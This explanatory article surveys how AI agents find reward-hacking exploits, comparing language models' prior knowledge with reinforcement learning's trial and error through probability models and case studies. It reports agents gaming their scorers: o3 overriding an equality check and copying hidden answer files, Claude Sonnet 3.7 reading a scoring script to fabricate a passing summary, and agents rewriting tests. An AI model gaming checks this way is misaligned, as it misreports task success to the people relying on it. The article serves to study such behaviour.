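# How AI agents find exploits: prior knowledge in language models versus trial and error in reinforcement learning

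## Two ways an agent can find an exploit

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour in which an AI agent scores well on a task without doing what the people who set the task wanted. An exploit is a particular way of doing this. For example, a boat in a racing game circles a lagoon to collect points and never finishes the race, and a coding assistant rewrites the test that should have checked its code. The boat's controller found its exploit by trial and error, starting with no knowledge of boats or races. The coding assistant had already been trained on a lot of writing about software testing. This difference may affect how soon exploits appear, whether people can foresee them, and whether closing one helps.

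### Agents, environments and scorers

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it. The environment is everything the agent can observe and act on during a task, including any files, tools and scoring code it can reach. The scorer is the program, test suite or judge that scores the agent's work. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to score, and a trajectory is the record of what the agent observed, wrote and did during an episode.

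In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) write an environment as a tuple, E = (O, A, T, R). O is the set of things the agent can observe, and A is the set of actions it can take. T gives the next observation after each action, and R gives the reward, a number that measures success. The tuple does not include the designer's intention, so an exploit is possible where R rewards something the designer did not want or where T allows a move the designer never thought of.

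Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising cases from AI research, gives the example of a household robot that may learn to push things under the table if it is rewarded for reducing visible clutter. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a vast body of internet writing and computer code, before it is given any specific task. Current language-model agents are trained in both ways, usually with pre-training first and then reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding.

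### Closed simulators and open computers

In a closed simulator, the action set A is short and fixed, such as the four moves in a grid puzzle or the arrow keys in a platform game. On an open computer, the possible actions are practically unlimited, and some of them can access material used for scoring. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave each model a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a Python interpreter, and tools to read and write files. In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records and write down their identifiers, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's model o3 did it in two steps by listing the contents of the task folder, finding a file of precomputed answers that the task description didn't mention, and copying the answers.

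A small change can turn one kind of environment into the other. Roth and colleagues took text games such as Wordle, each with a fixed set of moves, and added commands for listing, reading and writing files. They kept the reward R the same but expanded A to include the new commands and T to cover their effects. They also planted a hidden file containing the solution. Reading that file is an exploit that the original games had no action for.

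Prior knowledge is useful on an open computer because other people have already written down how the parts behave. Python compares two values in the same way on every machine, and manuals, source code and forum answers describe how. An agent that has learned this material can work out what an action will do before taking it. This is how o3 could replace the equality operator in a machine-learning library so that any answer counted as correct, a case that METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) documents. Agents in a hide-and-seek simulator had no such material to learn from when they exploited a quirk in how it applied forces to surf on boxes, so they had to discover the trick by trial and error. An agent able to read the simulator's source code might have deduced it, so whether a behavior counts as documented depends on what the agent has been able to read as well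 as on the software.

An agent without documentation has to explore, but no longer has to explore for long. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced games that have no instructions and are designed to avoid language and outside knowledge. Humans could solve all of them, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model scored 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning between steps, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model solved the games legitimately, so these results are not direct evidence about exploits, but they make it unsafe to assume that a language model will need millions of attempts in an unfamiliar world.

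Language models can take unintended short cuts in simulators too, so the difference between simulators and computers doesn't match the difference between blank-slate agents and language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models on small grid puzzles that researchers had designed in 2017 for reinforcement-learning agents. The models saw the grid, their own symbol and the list of moves, and had no training on the puzzles. In one puzzle, all four took a short cut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points there on the visible score and 13 on a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. The models may have done this partly because the prompts didn't tell them the goal. When the experimenters told one model in a different puzzle that it should complete laps of a track,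 its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, against a maximum of roughly 45. This suggests that ambiguity accounted for a good part of that model's failure, though another model completed the laps without being told.

### Exploration-driven and knowledge-driven discovery

In exploration-driven discovery, an agent finds an exploit by trying actions in the environment and keeping those that score well. In knowledge-driven discovery, it finds one by applying what it knew before it entered the environment. Neither process is directly visible from outside, but the two should produce different behaviour, and researchers can look for three such differences.

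One is the first-attempt rate, the share of runs in which the agent plans or tries an exploit before receiving any feedback on the task. Feedback means a score, a test result or anything else that indicates how well the agent is doing; looking through a folder does not count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured something close to this by running o3 twenty times on each version of a prompt and counting how often its first output described a plan to exploit the scorer. A blank-slate agent acts at random in its first episode, so its first-attempt rate depends on how easily random actions produce the exploit. An agent moving at random on a small grid will sometimes step back and forth over a square that gives points, but it will never type a working replacement for a Python function. A first-attempt rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate that random action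 would give.

Another sign that an agent relies on what it has read is that changing that knowledge, or hiding the cues that call it up, should change how fast the agent succeeds. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested this on people and found that prior knowledge helps much less when a game looks unfamiliar. Forty players finished an unexplained platform game in about 3,000 key presses. Another forty needed about 6,500 when the same game was redrawn so that ladders and enemies no longer looked like what they were. A reinforcement-learning agent took about 4 million actions on either version, because it had no prior knowledge of what the pictures showed. In a larger game, hiding every familiar visual cue raised the human time from about 2 minutes to 20, and the players' paths became almost random.

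The equivalent for language models is to vary the training documents, or the files the model can read, and measure the exploit rate, the share of runs that contain an exploit at any point. METR found that exploits were more than 43 times as common in a group of tasks where o3 could see the entire scoring function as in METR's other main group, and it thinks the visible code may have given o3 the idea. But the tasks in the first group were also harder and used different supporting software, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of seeing the code.

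The last sign is that the same exploit transfers to unfamiliar environments. Knowing how to override a comparison in Python helps against any scorer written in Python, whereas surfing on boxes works only in simulators with the same quirk. An agent that immediately uses an exploit in an environment new to it must have learned something relevant elsewhere, although transfer alone does not show where.

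### Where a language model's knowledge comes from

The exploit could have come from three sources. Pre-training text contains general facts about software and stories of people and programs cheating on tests. Reinforcement learning in other environments teaches the agent habits that once earned reward. The agent also gets information from whatever it opens and reads during the session.

Thaman's results show that pre-training alone cannot explain why models exploit. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pre-training but differ in their later training, which for R1-Zero was mainly reinforcement learning. On the same tasks, V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero had one of 13.9%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning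 problems, using environments unlike those in training. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier value. The average rise was 301% in coding environments and 43% in the others, and much of the training had consisted of coding. METR interprets its own findings similarly. Because a model receives no reward during an evaluation, METR takes cheating there as evidence that cheating was rewarded during training.

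Knowledge from earlier reinforcement learning also came from trial and error. The model tried something in a previous training environment, the attempt scored well, and the training algorithm made that behavior more likely. Exploration-driven and knowledge-driven discovery are therefore two ends of a range, and a real agent can fall anywhere along it.

Dharna and colleagues describe an exploit that involved both prior knowledge and trial and error. Researchers built a reward from a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in the dungeon game NetHack, then trained an agent on that reward by trial and error. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent learned to stay on the first level and eat a hallucinogenic mould, which made nearby monsters change appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle and the scorer registered a success.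 Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. The researchers guessed that the reward based on the language model had made the agent explore better, so it reached rarer parts of the game.

An agent can also find an exploit by reading files during the session, which fits neither category neatly. In the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was working through a set of data-entry tasks when it came to an article it had to summarise and found the file empty. It opened `reward.py`, the scoring script, saw that the script checked only the format of an answer, and invented a summary in the right format. The model learned of this flaw by reading the script, not from prior knowledge or by trying answers and watching the score, but it had to know Python already to understand the script. Cases like this are closer to prior knowledge than to trial and error, although whoever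 controls the files also controls some of the information the agent uses.

### Ability and propensity

The rise in exploit rates after reinforcement learning has more than one possible explanation. The models may have learned exploits, or become more willing to use them, or simply become more competent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models without the extra training often made so little progress in the harder environments, data entry among them, that they never reached the point where an exploit was available. Two quantities are involved:

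P(exploit) = P(finds it) × P(uses it, given that it has found it)

How often an agent uses exploits depends on its ability to find them and its propensity to use the ones it can find. The distinction hardly matters for a blank-slate agent. METR points out that the boat-racing agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was exploiting anything. It had no reason to avoid an exploit, so its exploit rate measured only its ability to find one. A language model can recognise an exploit and decline to use it, so a low exploit rate could reflect either low ability or low propensity.

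One way to separate a model's ability to find exploits from its tendency to use them is to make the exploits very easy to find. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built most of their environments around exploits that take little skill, such as filling in an answer where the question is missing, so that differences between capable models mostly reflect their tendency to use exploits. They acknowledge that such environments may miss the more elaborate exploits of the strongest models. In Thaman's benchmark, models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks showed higher rates on harder variants, where honest work was less likely to succeed. Those models could presumably find exploits on the standard tasks too, but didn't use them when honest work was easier. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) distinguishes a model's understanding of what a scorer will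 accept from its use of that understanding. Training to follow instructions appeared to strengthen the understanding, while safety behaviour partly kept the model from using it to exploit the scorer.

### Timing, predictability and patchability

Timing can be measured as the number of episodes an agent completes before its first exploit. That number is zero if the agent exploits the scorer in its first episode, and the first-attempt rate counts only the runs in which it did so before receiving any feedback. Roth and colleagues let a model play ten games in a row with its memory intact, treat the series as one trajectory, and plot the share of trajectories with an exploit by each game. The unit matters when comparing studies, since a single episode for a language model may contain dozens of commands and a lot of reasoning.

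Testing whether exploits are predictable requires writing down a forecast before the run. The forecaster can list the exploits that might occur or estimate the exploit rate, then compare the forecast with what happens. Someone who has read the same manuals as the model has a fair chance of listing the possible exploits. Estimating the rate takes a different skill, because the rate depends on the model's propensity to use those exploits, which no manual covers. A model's propensity to use one exploit is also an unreliable guide to its propensity to use another. In tests by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution file but exploited a planted bug in 28% of trajectories.

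Patchability is the change in the exploit rate after a patch, which is a change to the environment or scorer that closes an exploit. Thaman's patches, such as removing access to the grader's files, lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of its starting value, without reducing task success. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success has to be measured too, because a patch that made the task impossible could also lower the exploit rate. The rate after the patch also has to include exploits of every kind, since an agent may switch to another exploit when one is closed.

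## How long discovery takes: the probability behind it

Most of the difference in timing between a blank-slate agent and a language model comes down to one number: p, the probability that a single attempt hits the exploit. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities with which it would try each course of action before any feedback from the environment, and p is the share of the prior that falls on the exploit. If attempts are independent and p stays fixed, the chance that n attempts all miss is (1 − p)^n, so

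P(at least one hit in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The first hit takes 1/p attempts on average. When p is small, the chance of at least one hit reaches 50% sooner, after about 0.69/p attempts.

Suppose an agent picks among ten actions at random, and an exploit needs one exact sequence of six. There are a million possible six-action sequences, so the chance of finding the exploit in one attempt is p = 10^-6. The agent has a 50% chance of finding it within about 693,000 attempts, and a seventh required action would multiply that number by ten. If a language model instead tries the exploit in one attempt out of twenty because it has read about similar ones, then p = 0.05, and it reaches a 50% chance within 14 attempts.

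The blind agent needs so many tries only if it gets no reward until the sixth action, and games often reward earlier actions. If each correct action earned a point, the agent could learn the actions one at a time, at about ten tries each, or around 60 in total. The racing boat collected points all the way round its loop, so its exploit was probably much easier to learn than the length of the loop suggests.

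### What training adds

Reinforcement learning makes a very large number of attempts, because each training step draws a new batch of samples from the current model. If each sample has probability p = 0.001 of finding the exploit, a step with 256 samples finds it at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^256, or about 23%. Over a hundred steps, about 26 samples find it on average, even if training has not yet made the exploit more likely. A tester who tried the same model a hundred times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the exploit.

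| Probability per attempt (p) | Attempts for even odds | Mean wait | Chance of a hit in one step of 256 | Mean hits in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | about 693,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1,000 | 23% | 26 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 20 | over 99.9% | 1,280 |

Developers can estimate p by sampling a model before training and counting hits. After the first hit, the algorithm still has to make the behaviour common. In one training experiment on LeetCode programming problems, discovery took 80 to 100 steps.

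Whether training reinforces a hit depends on how the other samples for the same task scored. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, draws a group of samples for each task, subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the model's probability of producing that sample.

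Suppose each of eight attempts in a group gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. On a hard task, seven honest attempts fail and one exploit passes. The average reward is 0.125, and the exploit's advantage is about 2.6. On an easier task, six honest attempts and the exploit pass, and one attempt fails. The exploit's advantage falls to about 0.4, the same as that of each honest success. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Hard tasks therefore favour exploits, because no honest attempts succeed and get the same advantage. Easy tasks can still favour an exploit if it scores higher than honest work, for example when the reward measures speed and the exploit tampers with the clock.

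A model can get stuck when every sample in a group fails, because all the advantages are again zero. Some training methods avoid this by giving failures a negative reward without subtracting the group average, which at least makes the failed attempts less likely and shifts probability to untried ones. Partial credit also helps, because it gives near misses a higher reward than other failures.

### Coverage: what the starting model makes reachable

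Researchers use the word coverage for how much probability the starting model gives to a strategy that scores well. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π_ref is the starting model, and π* is the highest-scoring model that training could produce. Informally, C is the number of responses one must draw from the starting model to get a high reward by chance, so a high C means poor coverage. If π* almost always uses one exploit, and the starting model uses it with probability p, then C is about 1/p, the mean wait from the first formula.

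Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage increases the computation needed, whatever the algorithm. In their framework, an algorithm must draw a number of responses on the order of C or exp(R/β), whichever is smaller, unless it scores a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. R is the range of the reward, and β is the weight of a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Their proof uses a case where a single hidden response earns a high reward. The algorithm can keep sampling from the starting model until that response appears, or it can search blindly through the model's settings until one makes the response likely, which takes exponentially many tries.

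The second term is needed because the penalty limits how far training can multiply any probability. With a reward of 1, an exploit that starts at one in a million can make up half of the best policy's attempts only if β is below about 0.07. For an exploit that starts at 5%, β only has to be below about 0.34. Some training recipes drop the penalty, which removes this limit.

Clever exploration can reduce the number of responses that need scoring by choosing which ones to check, but the algorithm still has to generate the candidates. The theorem covers a simple class of models, in which training only reweights fixed features of each response, so it only suggests what to expect from large neural networks. Foster and colleagues also show that, under a further assumption about the best policy, exploring one step at a time replaces coverage of the whole response with coverage of each token, the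 word fragments a model uses to build text. The saving is similar to that of the blind agent that earned a point for every correct action.

### Does reinforcement learning find strategies the base model lacks?

If coverage alone determined what a model could learn, training could only make common what the starting model already did occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is roughly what happens. They compared base models (the models before reinforcement learning) with their trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem with success probability p, the expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as in the waiting-time model.

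The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During another training run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that more questions lost a verified solution during reinforcement learning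 than gained one.

The best evidence on the other side comes from puzzles that no base model could have read about. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) rewrote Manufactoria, a browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, as a programming task with a new syntax and new puzzles. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training it on a pass-or-fail reward did not help, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the fraction of test cases passed for a while before switching back to pass-or-fail. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

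A model can score zero at pass@128 even if p is above zero. The base model failed about 12,800 times, 128 on each of 100 test puzzles. If its chance of success were one in 20,000 per attempt, it would still have had better than even odds of failing every time. At that rate, the roughly 346,000 attempts in training (450 steps of 768 attempts each) would produce about 17 successes. Yue and colleagues concede a version of this point, noting that even random typing would solve any problem given an astronomical number of attempts. Part of the dispute is therefore about how rare a strategy must be to count as missing from the base model. For predicting exploits, the useful threshold is the number of attempts in the planned training run, which is usually far above the 128 or 256 used in these comparisons.

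Researchers also disagree about what the decline in pass@k shows. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that pass@256 saturates very early. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of eight already has a pass@256 of practically 1, so further training on that problem cannot raise the figure and may make rare solutions to other problems even rarer. In their first experiment, some problems that a base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable. Luck would explain some of the gains, since a model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time and may succeed in the next 256 with no training. Their second experiment is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems with no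 success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, whereas updating only on problems that the model often solved lowered it.

Later studies suggest that the outcome depends on what the model has already learned:

- In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only where pre-training had left room for improvement and the training tasks were difficult but within reach.
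- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains at both pass@1 and pass@32 when reinforcement learning started straight from a pre-training checkpoint. When the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made existing successes more reliable.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five parts. A model that knew the individual skills but had seen no examples of combining them did not improve, although earlier work had found that such combining can be learned.

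In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Some networks started from random weights, and others were first pre-trained on data in which certain digits were much more common than others. Pass@k fell only in the pre-trained networks. The more uneven the pre-training data, the longer the networks took to learn the rare digits. In both these networks and language models, training on hard cases extended what the model could do, but prolonged training on them made it forget easy ones. A prior therefore speeds up the discovery of whatever it favours but can slow the discovery of everything else.

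All of these studies counted correct solutions, not exploits, so applying their results to exploits is an extrapolation. It seems fairly safe for exploits built from familiar parts, such as editing a test file, because a model trained on code will give them some probability and training will include enough attempts to find them. But a language model may take nearly as long as an agent without prior knowledge to find an exploit that depends on an undocumented quirk and earns no reward until it is complete.

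### Estimating what has not turned up yet

So far p has been the probability of a known exploit. A developer who has tested an agent for a week also wants the probability of exploits that nobody has seen. Software testers face the same problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs to find bugs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a solution from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a forest holds from the ones they have caught. The Good-Turing estimate is

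P(next trial shows a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of trials and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The idea is that kinds seen once carry most of the information about kinds not seen at all. If many things have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up.

Böhme fuzzed an image-processing library and counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives a probability of about 7 in a million that the next input would reveal a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs there were 95 such paths, and the probability had fallen to about 8 in ten million. The expected wait for a new path grew from 1.5 minutes to 15.

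For exploits, the calculation might start with an agent that runs 2,000 episodes, in which reviewers find seven kinds of exploit that appear 41, 12, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three kinds appeared once, so the chance that the next episode shows a new kind is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, the average wait for a new kind is about 670 episodes. A related formula that Böhme uses estimates the total number of kinds by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. That gives 7 + 9/4, or about nine kinds, of which about two are still unseen.

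If testing has found no exploits, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, which is too optimistic. Böhme avoids this by counting something more common than bugs. The image library he tested never crashed during a week of fuzzing, but a crash would have meant a new path, so the chance of a new path was an upper limit on the chance of a new crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same use of the estimate for campaigns that have exposed no errors. A developer could group an agent's episodes by which files it opened and which commands it ran, and use the number of patterns seen exactly once as f₁. The limit holds only if any new exploit would show up as a new pattern.

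The estimate fails when the sampler changes. Böhme restricts his claims to inputs that the same fuzzer could generate from the same starting files, and a new language model amounts to a new fuzzer. Suppose an exploit had p = 10^-6 under the old model. It would almost certainly not appear in the 2,000 episodes, and the estimate of 0.15% would be reasonable. If the new model has read a description of the exploit and p rises to 0.05, the exploit has about a 50% chance of appearing within 14 episodes, and no one could have predicted this from the old counts.

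Reinforcement learning also changes the sampler, but more gradually. Böhme's fuzzer had a mild form of the problem, because it built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new code. Ten minutes into one run, a related formula predicted that the share of the program's statements covered would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% over the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. The forecasts were mostly good after the first hour, so such estimates can still be useful when the sampler adapts, but they are least reliable just after the agent has found something new.

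### The rising price of the next exploit

Random testing also needs more computation for each new bug as it goes on. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed over four CPU-years of fuzzing on nearly 300 programs. They simulated adding machines by rescaling the times in their data, and assumed that coordination added no overhead. Under these conditions, 512 machines would find in under a minute the same bugs that one machine had found in almost six hours. But finding each additional bug within the same time limit required multiplying the number of machines.

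They explain this by applying the waiting-time formula to each kind of bug and adding up the results. If kind i has probability p_i of being found in a single test, the expected number of kinds found in n tests is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. If five exploits have probabilities of one in ten, one in a hundred, and so on down to one in 100,000, the chance of finding each one reaches 50% after about 7, 69, 693, 6,900 and 69,000 tests, respectively. Each exploit therefore takes about ten times as many tests to find as the one before, and a developer who runs ten times as many tests should expect to find roughly one more exploit from this list.

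This is mildly reassuring for an agent that explores blindly. Once testers have fixed the exploits they found, users running the same agent would need many times as many episodes as the testers ran to find many more. The reassurance doesn't hold if the agent gains better knowledge, because an exploit it was among the least likely to find can become one of the most likely without anyone running more tests.

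### Linked attempts and propensity

The formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but a language model's attempts may be neither. An exploit rate of 5% could mean that the model exploits every task one time in twenty, or that it always exploits 5% of tasks and never the rest. In the second case, a hundred more attempts at one of the other tasks will find nothing. Attempts are also not independent when an agent keeps its memory between games, as in the experiment by Roth and colleagues, because it can use an error message from the third game to plan the fourth.

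In training, attempts affect one another mainly because each hit raises the chance of the next. Suppose, for illustration, that every hit raises p by a tenth of its current value, starting from p = 0.001 with 256 samples per step. It takes about 20 steps for p to double, then 10 to double again, then 5. Within about 40 steps the exploit appears in nearly every sample, though it was hardly noticeable for the first 20. The model of Sun and colleagues had a similar learning curve, with hundreds of steps of near-total failure before a sudden success. Someone watching the exploit rate could easily conclude during the slow phase that the model was safe.

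The formulas also don't separate ability from propensity, since p is the product of the two. One language model might find an exploit in half its attempts but use it only once in every 500 times it finds it. Another might find the exploit once in 1,000 attempts and always use it. Both have p = 0.001 and therefore the same waiting times. If a change in the instructions makes the first model use the exploit whenever it finds it, its p rises to 0.5. The same change leaves the second model's p at 0.001, because that model already uses the exploit every time.

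## Exploits found by agents that started without knowledge

### Hide-and-seek

Researchers seldom recorded how long a blank-slate agent took to find its exploit, with hide-and-seek the main exception. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams of agents in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of it, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders gained a point at each step if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching the objects.

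At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building forts by locking boxes together or against walls. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to push a ramp up to a fort and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that held on to the box beneath it carried the box with it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool.

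Of these strategies, only box surfing is an exploit, since the researchers wanted the agents to build forts and use ramps. The legitimate strategies also took tens of millions of episodes to emerge, so the agents' slow learning explains the delay at least as much as the obscurity of the flaw does.

Over the 380 million episodes, the skills agents had already learned shaped what they tried next, so their exploration was not simply random. Seekers had little use for a moving box until the hiders had learned to build forts and lock the ramps away. By then, the seekers were good at finding ramps, climbing them and grabbing boxes. Training had already made most of the steps common, so the seekers had to find only the remaining ones by chance. The waiting-time formula doesn't fit this kind of search because it assumes a fixed probability per attempt. The probability of box surfing was probably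 close to zero for much of the run and rose as the hiders' new strategies made it more worth trying.

The search also took fairly little time. A standard training run reached ramp defence in 34 hours, after 132.3 million episodes at about 1,100 per second. (In the approximate milestones above, this stage comes at 110 million.) At that speed, 380 million episodes would take about four days.

Whether the agents got that far depended on the training set-up. Each update normally used a batch of 64,000 short chunks of play. With batches half that size, the agents needed only slightly more episodes, but runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put a single agent on each team, the agents got through only two of the six stages. A developer who had used only the unsuccessful set-ups would have seen no box surfing and might have concluded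 that the simulator was sound.

Small changes to the reward also affected how much training the agents needed to find an exploit. In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, they learned after about 70 billion samples to push the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and box them in. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food. This version penalised hiders for standing near the outer wall after the preparation phase. The hiders learned the trick after 35 billion samples without the penalty, and after 140 billion when it applied for the whole episode.

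An earlier build of the main game had a much simpler exploit. Dharna and colleagues report that the arena had no edges, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers. The team closed off the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues don't say how many episodes the hiders took to find this exploit. It probably appeared far sooner than box surfing, because it required little more than running away, which was the first thing the hiders learned in the later version.

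### Q*bert

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes a level by changing the colour of every platform. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes neural networks trained to play it with an evolution strategy, which improves a network by random variation and selection. Training started from a random network with 1.7 million parameters. In each round, the algorithm made 798 slightly altered copies, let each play one game, and built the next network from a weighted average of the 50 best. A run lasted ten hours on 400 processors.

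One network found a previously unknown bug. It finished the first level and then hopped from platform to platform in a seemingly random order. Instead of the game advancing to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. The researchers could not explain why. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) add in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that the previous best score was around 24,000, and that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug either.

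The exploit was unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues carried out three training runs and tested the final network from each in 30 games. The average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The network that had found the bug scored low in 22 of its 30 games, although only the starting conditions differed between games. Eight games at almost a million points each would be enough to produce its average of 263,242. The network had apparently learned a series of hops that triggered the bug from some starting conditions, but could not adapt the series to others. An agent that knew what caused the bug could presumably have triggered it much more often.

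An exploit like this is easy to miss. Networks saved after two hours of training or less averaged at most 8,000 points, so the exploit seems to have become established later. Three runs of a different evolution strategy with the same time budget averaged at most 12,775 points. One case in these six runs is too few to estimate how often agents find the exploit, but a researcher who had trained only one network would probably not have seen the bug.

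Another network repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge, scoring points for each enemy's death instead of finishing the level. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points to win it back. Lehman and colleagues write that the game did not count the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers, so even first-hand accounts can disagree on basic details.

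### Exploits without a count

The boat-racing agent in the game CoastRunners scored about 20% higher than human players by circling in a lagoon where three targets worth points kept reappearing, even though it crashed into other boats and caught fire. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been laid out slightly differently. They don't say how many episodes the agent took to learn this.

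In the evolved radio case, partial credit led the search to an exploit. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to wire up an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, and deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set its frequency. To give the search somewhere to start, they rewarded any output signal, even noise. Dharna and colleagues recount that one circuit earned a near-perfect score by using the tracks on its circuit board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The scorer sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, during which the amplified signal was stable enough to pass.

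Search that starts without knowledge can also find exploits very quickly. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 project in which Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and sometimes came out as zero, which the scoring program counted as a perfectly gentle landing. If many random programs brake this hard, the search is likely to find such an exploit early.

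Another case in the same collection supports this explanation, although it involves a legitimate solution. Watson and Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light and wondered whether they would find the textbook design, which steers with small corrections. Many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. The researchers found that a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while the textbook design required finely balanced settings. An agent without prior knowledge tends to first find the behavior that random settings produce most often.

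### Planted bugs

Experiments with planted bugs give better counts, because the researchers know what there is to find. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022) tested RELINE, which trains agents to find places where a game slows down. In Ms. Pac-Man, they treated four gates in the maze as simulated bugs. The RELINE agent got 1 point for every dot it ate and 50 points the first time it reached each gate in an episode. A baseline agent got points only for dots, and a third agent moved at random. The two learning agents trained for 1,000 episodes and then played 1,000 more. The researchers repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

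They did the same with CartPole, in which the player moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They planted one bug on each side of the starting position and trained the agent for 3,200 episodes.

| Bugs found within one episode | RELINE | Baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
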